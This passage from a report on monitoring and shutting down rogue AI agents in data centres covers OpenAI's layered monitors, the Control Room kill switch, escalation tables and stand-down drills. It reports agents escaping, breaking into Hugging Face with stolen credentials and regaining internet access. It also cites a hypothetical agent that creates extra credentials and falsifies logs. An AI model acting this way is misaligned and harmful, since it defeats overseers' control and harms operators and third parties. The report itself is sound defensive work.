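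OpenAI now combines several kinds of test in a four-layer system, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and OpenAI accepts many false alarms from them to miss less. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that passed the initial screening for further review, which helps to show what the screening misses. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing that it covers.

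Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A live case in September is better evidence than a replay. The system flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

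Nobody has published comparable error rates for unsanctioned inference in a data centre, so an auditor who finds an unexplained key or connection can't calculate how likely it is to belong to a stray agent. Operators could start collecting this data by recording what each flag turned out to be. After a year they would know how many flags were false, though not how many agents they had missed.

### Finding the cause

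A flag can be right that something is wrong without identifying who or what caused it.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault | The mismatch disappears when the auditor repeats the calculation |
| Software error | Other jobs with the same software version show the same mismatch |
| Careless employee | Someone recognises the job and can explain it |
| Intruder | Logins from unfamiliar places, or a credential that its owner did not use |
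| AI system | The agent's logs show it taking the action at the time of the alert |

Hardware faults should explain few mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors. The first found up to one error per billion hours of a device's computation, and the second found up to thirty. At the higher rate, the example facility would have one memory error about every five months, counting each accelerator as one device. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, and they cover only memory, so faults of all kinds are probably more common.

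Intruders and AI agents can be hard to tell apart, because both may use stolen credentials. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask about its own data, as Fortune reports. OpenAI took another three days to conclude that its agents were responsible.

In a large attack, a mistake about the cause could lead a government to act against the wrong party. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organisation, in which participants played senior security officials who had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent, and therefore stressed the need to attribute such an attack quickly. A data centre that could show which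 account and machines had sent the traffic would help with attribution, even if it could not show whether a person was behind them.

Uncertainty about the cause also helps dishonest operators. An operator that expects the auditor to dismiss odd results as malfunctions can risk a small violation and blame a faulty chip. But if the auditor treats every software bug as a violation, honest operators will stop cooperating. The two sides could agree in advance how many unexplained faults are normal. If an honest facility averages one a month and the faults are independent, it will have five or more in the same month only about once in 270 months, so that many would justify a closer look.

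For findings that remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps. The inspector first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious activity more intensively than would be practical everywhere. For example, an auditor who normally re-runs 0.1 per cent of records could re-run every record from one account. If that isn't enough, more people may examine the operator's declarations directly, starting with the operator's own employees. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

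Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties for ambiguous violations, to stop anyone from combining several of them into a serious one. Such penalties make sense against a state that may be cheating, but they could discourage an operator that finds a stray agent from reporting it.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Whether to stop a job depends on more than the chance that the flag is right. Stopping it is worthwhile when:

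chance the flag is right × harm of waiting > chance it is wrong × harm of stopping

If 3 per cent of flags are right, suspension on the classifier's flag alone is justified only if waiting after a correct flag would be about 31 times as harmful as a mistaken stop. If a second independent test confirms the flag, waiting only has to be about as harmful as a mistaken stop. The classifier's flag by itself is therefore enough reason for a phone call, but rarely for a suspension.

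Suppose the flagged job belongs to a hospital that uses a model to read emergency scans, or to a bank that screens payments for fraud. The operator could escalate through the following steps as the evidence gets stronger.

| Step | Harm if the job is legitimate | Harm of delay if it is not | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the account holder | A few minutes of staff time | Nobody who knows the job has looked at it | Operator's staff on duty |
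| Preserve evidence | The operator holds a sealed copy of patients' or payment data | Logs expire, or the agent deletes them | Operator's staff; the customer or a court decides who may open the copy |
| Restrict network access | Some scans or payments may not arrive | The agent can attack others or copy itself | Operator's security lead |
| Suspend the job | Patients wait longer; the bank holds payments or lets them through unchecked | The agent keeps working | Customer, or the operator's incident lead if the customer can't be reached in time |
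| Isolate the servers | Other jobs on those machines stop too | The agent may spread to neighbouring machines | Operator's senior management |
| Notify authorities | Investigators may look into an innocent customer | Other victims get no warning | Operator's management and lawyers, at once if lives are in danger |

The order should change if waiting for a reply would be dangerous. Preserving evidence before contacting the account holder is also safer if an agent might be reading their messages. Responders can destroy evidence without knowing it exists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that rebuilding the company's package store in July also cleared the agents' message board, which the leaders handling the incident did not know about.

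Restricting network access is often a good compromise, because the operator can block unfamiliar destinations while leaving the hospital's connection to its scanners open. This may not be enough if the agent's software runs in one place and its model in another. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may also need to break the link between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

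It is harder to decide who has the authority to suspend a workload. For AI built into business software, IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* discusses whether the supplier or the customer's technology chief should make that decision. In a rented data centre, the contract should settle this in advance. The hospital could name someone who can be reached by phone at any hour, list the jobs that the operator may pause without asking, and arrange for doctors to read scans if the model stops.

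OpenAI has a stricter rule for its own work. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to the most severe cases, and the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule suits a research cluster, where a mistaken pause mostly wastes time and money. At the hospital, it could stop emergency scans from being read because nobody answered a call at night.

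Governments have less guidance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is such a threshold, but it binds only OpenAI.

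### Ways to stop an agent

OpenAI has also built Control Room, a central system for stopping its research jobs, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research job has its own identifier, and any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the job. The model can take up to 35 seconds to stop after that decision because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions.

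If Control Room fails, or an attacker disables it, requests to the models stop until it recovers. OpenAI introduced this for its most advanced research before extending it to other work. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system, which is close to what an audit for unsanctioned AI would do. These are OpenAI's own claims about its research machines, and a company that rents out accelerators could not impose the same arrangement on models it doesn't control.

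Other companies sell tools for stopping agents. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security firm CrowdStrike's tool terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security firm, objects that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. The objection is fair for the example facility, where the operator might be able to stop any of the 400 customers' agents but not know which customer's to stop.

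Organisations can at least test in advance whether they can shut an AI agent down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", which check that an agent ordered to stop has lost access to systems and is no longer doing anything. It argues that drills must include agents working as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

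Cutting the electricity is a poor last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut power to a data centre quickly. Data centres also kept running on backup power in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case that could easily happen in a rented facility. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and runs it as an agent on leased machines. The agent creates extra credentials under the firm's verified account and gives the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or the hardware. The data centre operator could shut the machines down, but it might refuse or be impossible to reach, and a court order would take time.

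### When stopping one copy is not enough

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In an example from Gulf News, a payment instruction that an agent has sent to another system may still go through after the agent stops. The agent may also be able to restart, or have a copy on machines that nobody has checked.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates *containment*, which halts an incident, from *threat neutralisation*, which removes its cause. If responders lift containment without removing the cause, the danger returns. The paper is about catastrophes, but something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI in July, when agents got back onto the internet soon after staff had removed exposed credentials and blocked a known route to administrator access.

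Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, he favours automatic circuit-breakers that people can quickly reset, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Deliberate resistance requires planned, escalating measures, because the AI system can adapt to each one and leave dormant copies behind. A data centre operator will seldom know at first which kind of incident it faces. It can begin with a quick, reversible pause, but should investigate before restarting the job.

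At the drug-research firm, that would mean cancelling the shared key and any others made with it, deleting timers nobody recognises, and searching the firm's storage for copied models. If the agent used the firm's own model, the firm should also check every program that can send requests to that model. The operator can't search other data centres, but it can give them the addresses the agent contacted and the hashes of the agent's files so they can look for copies.
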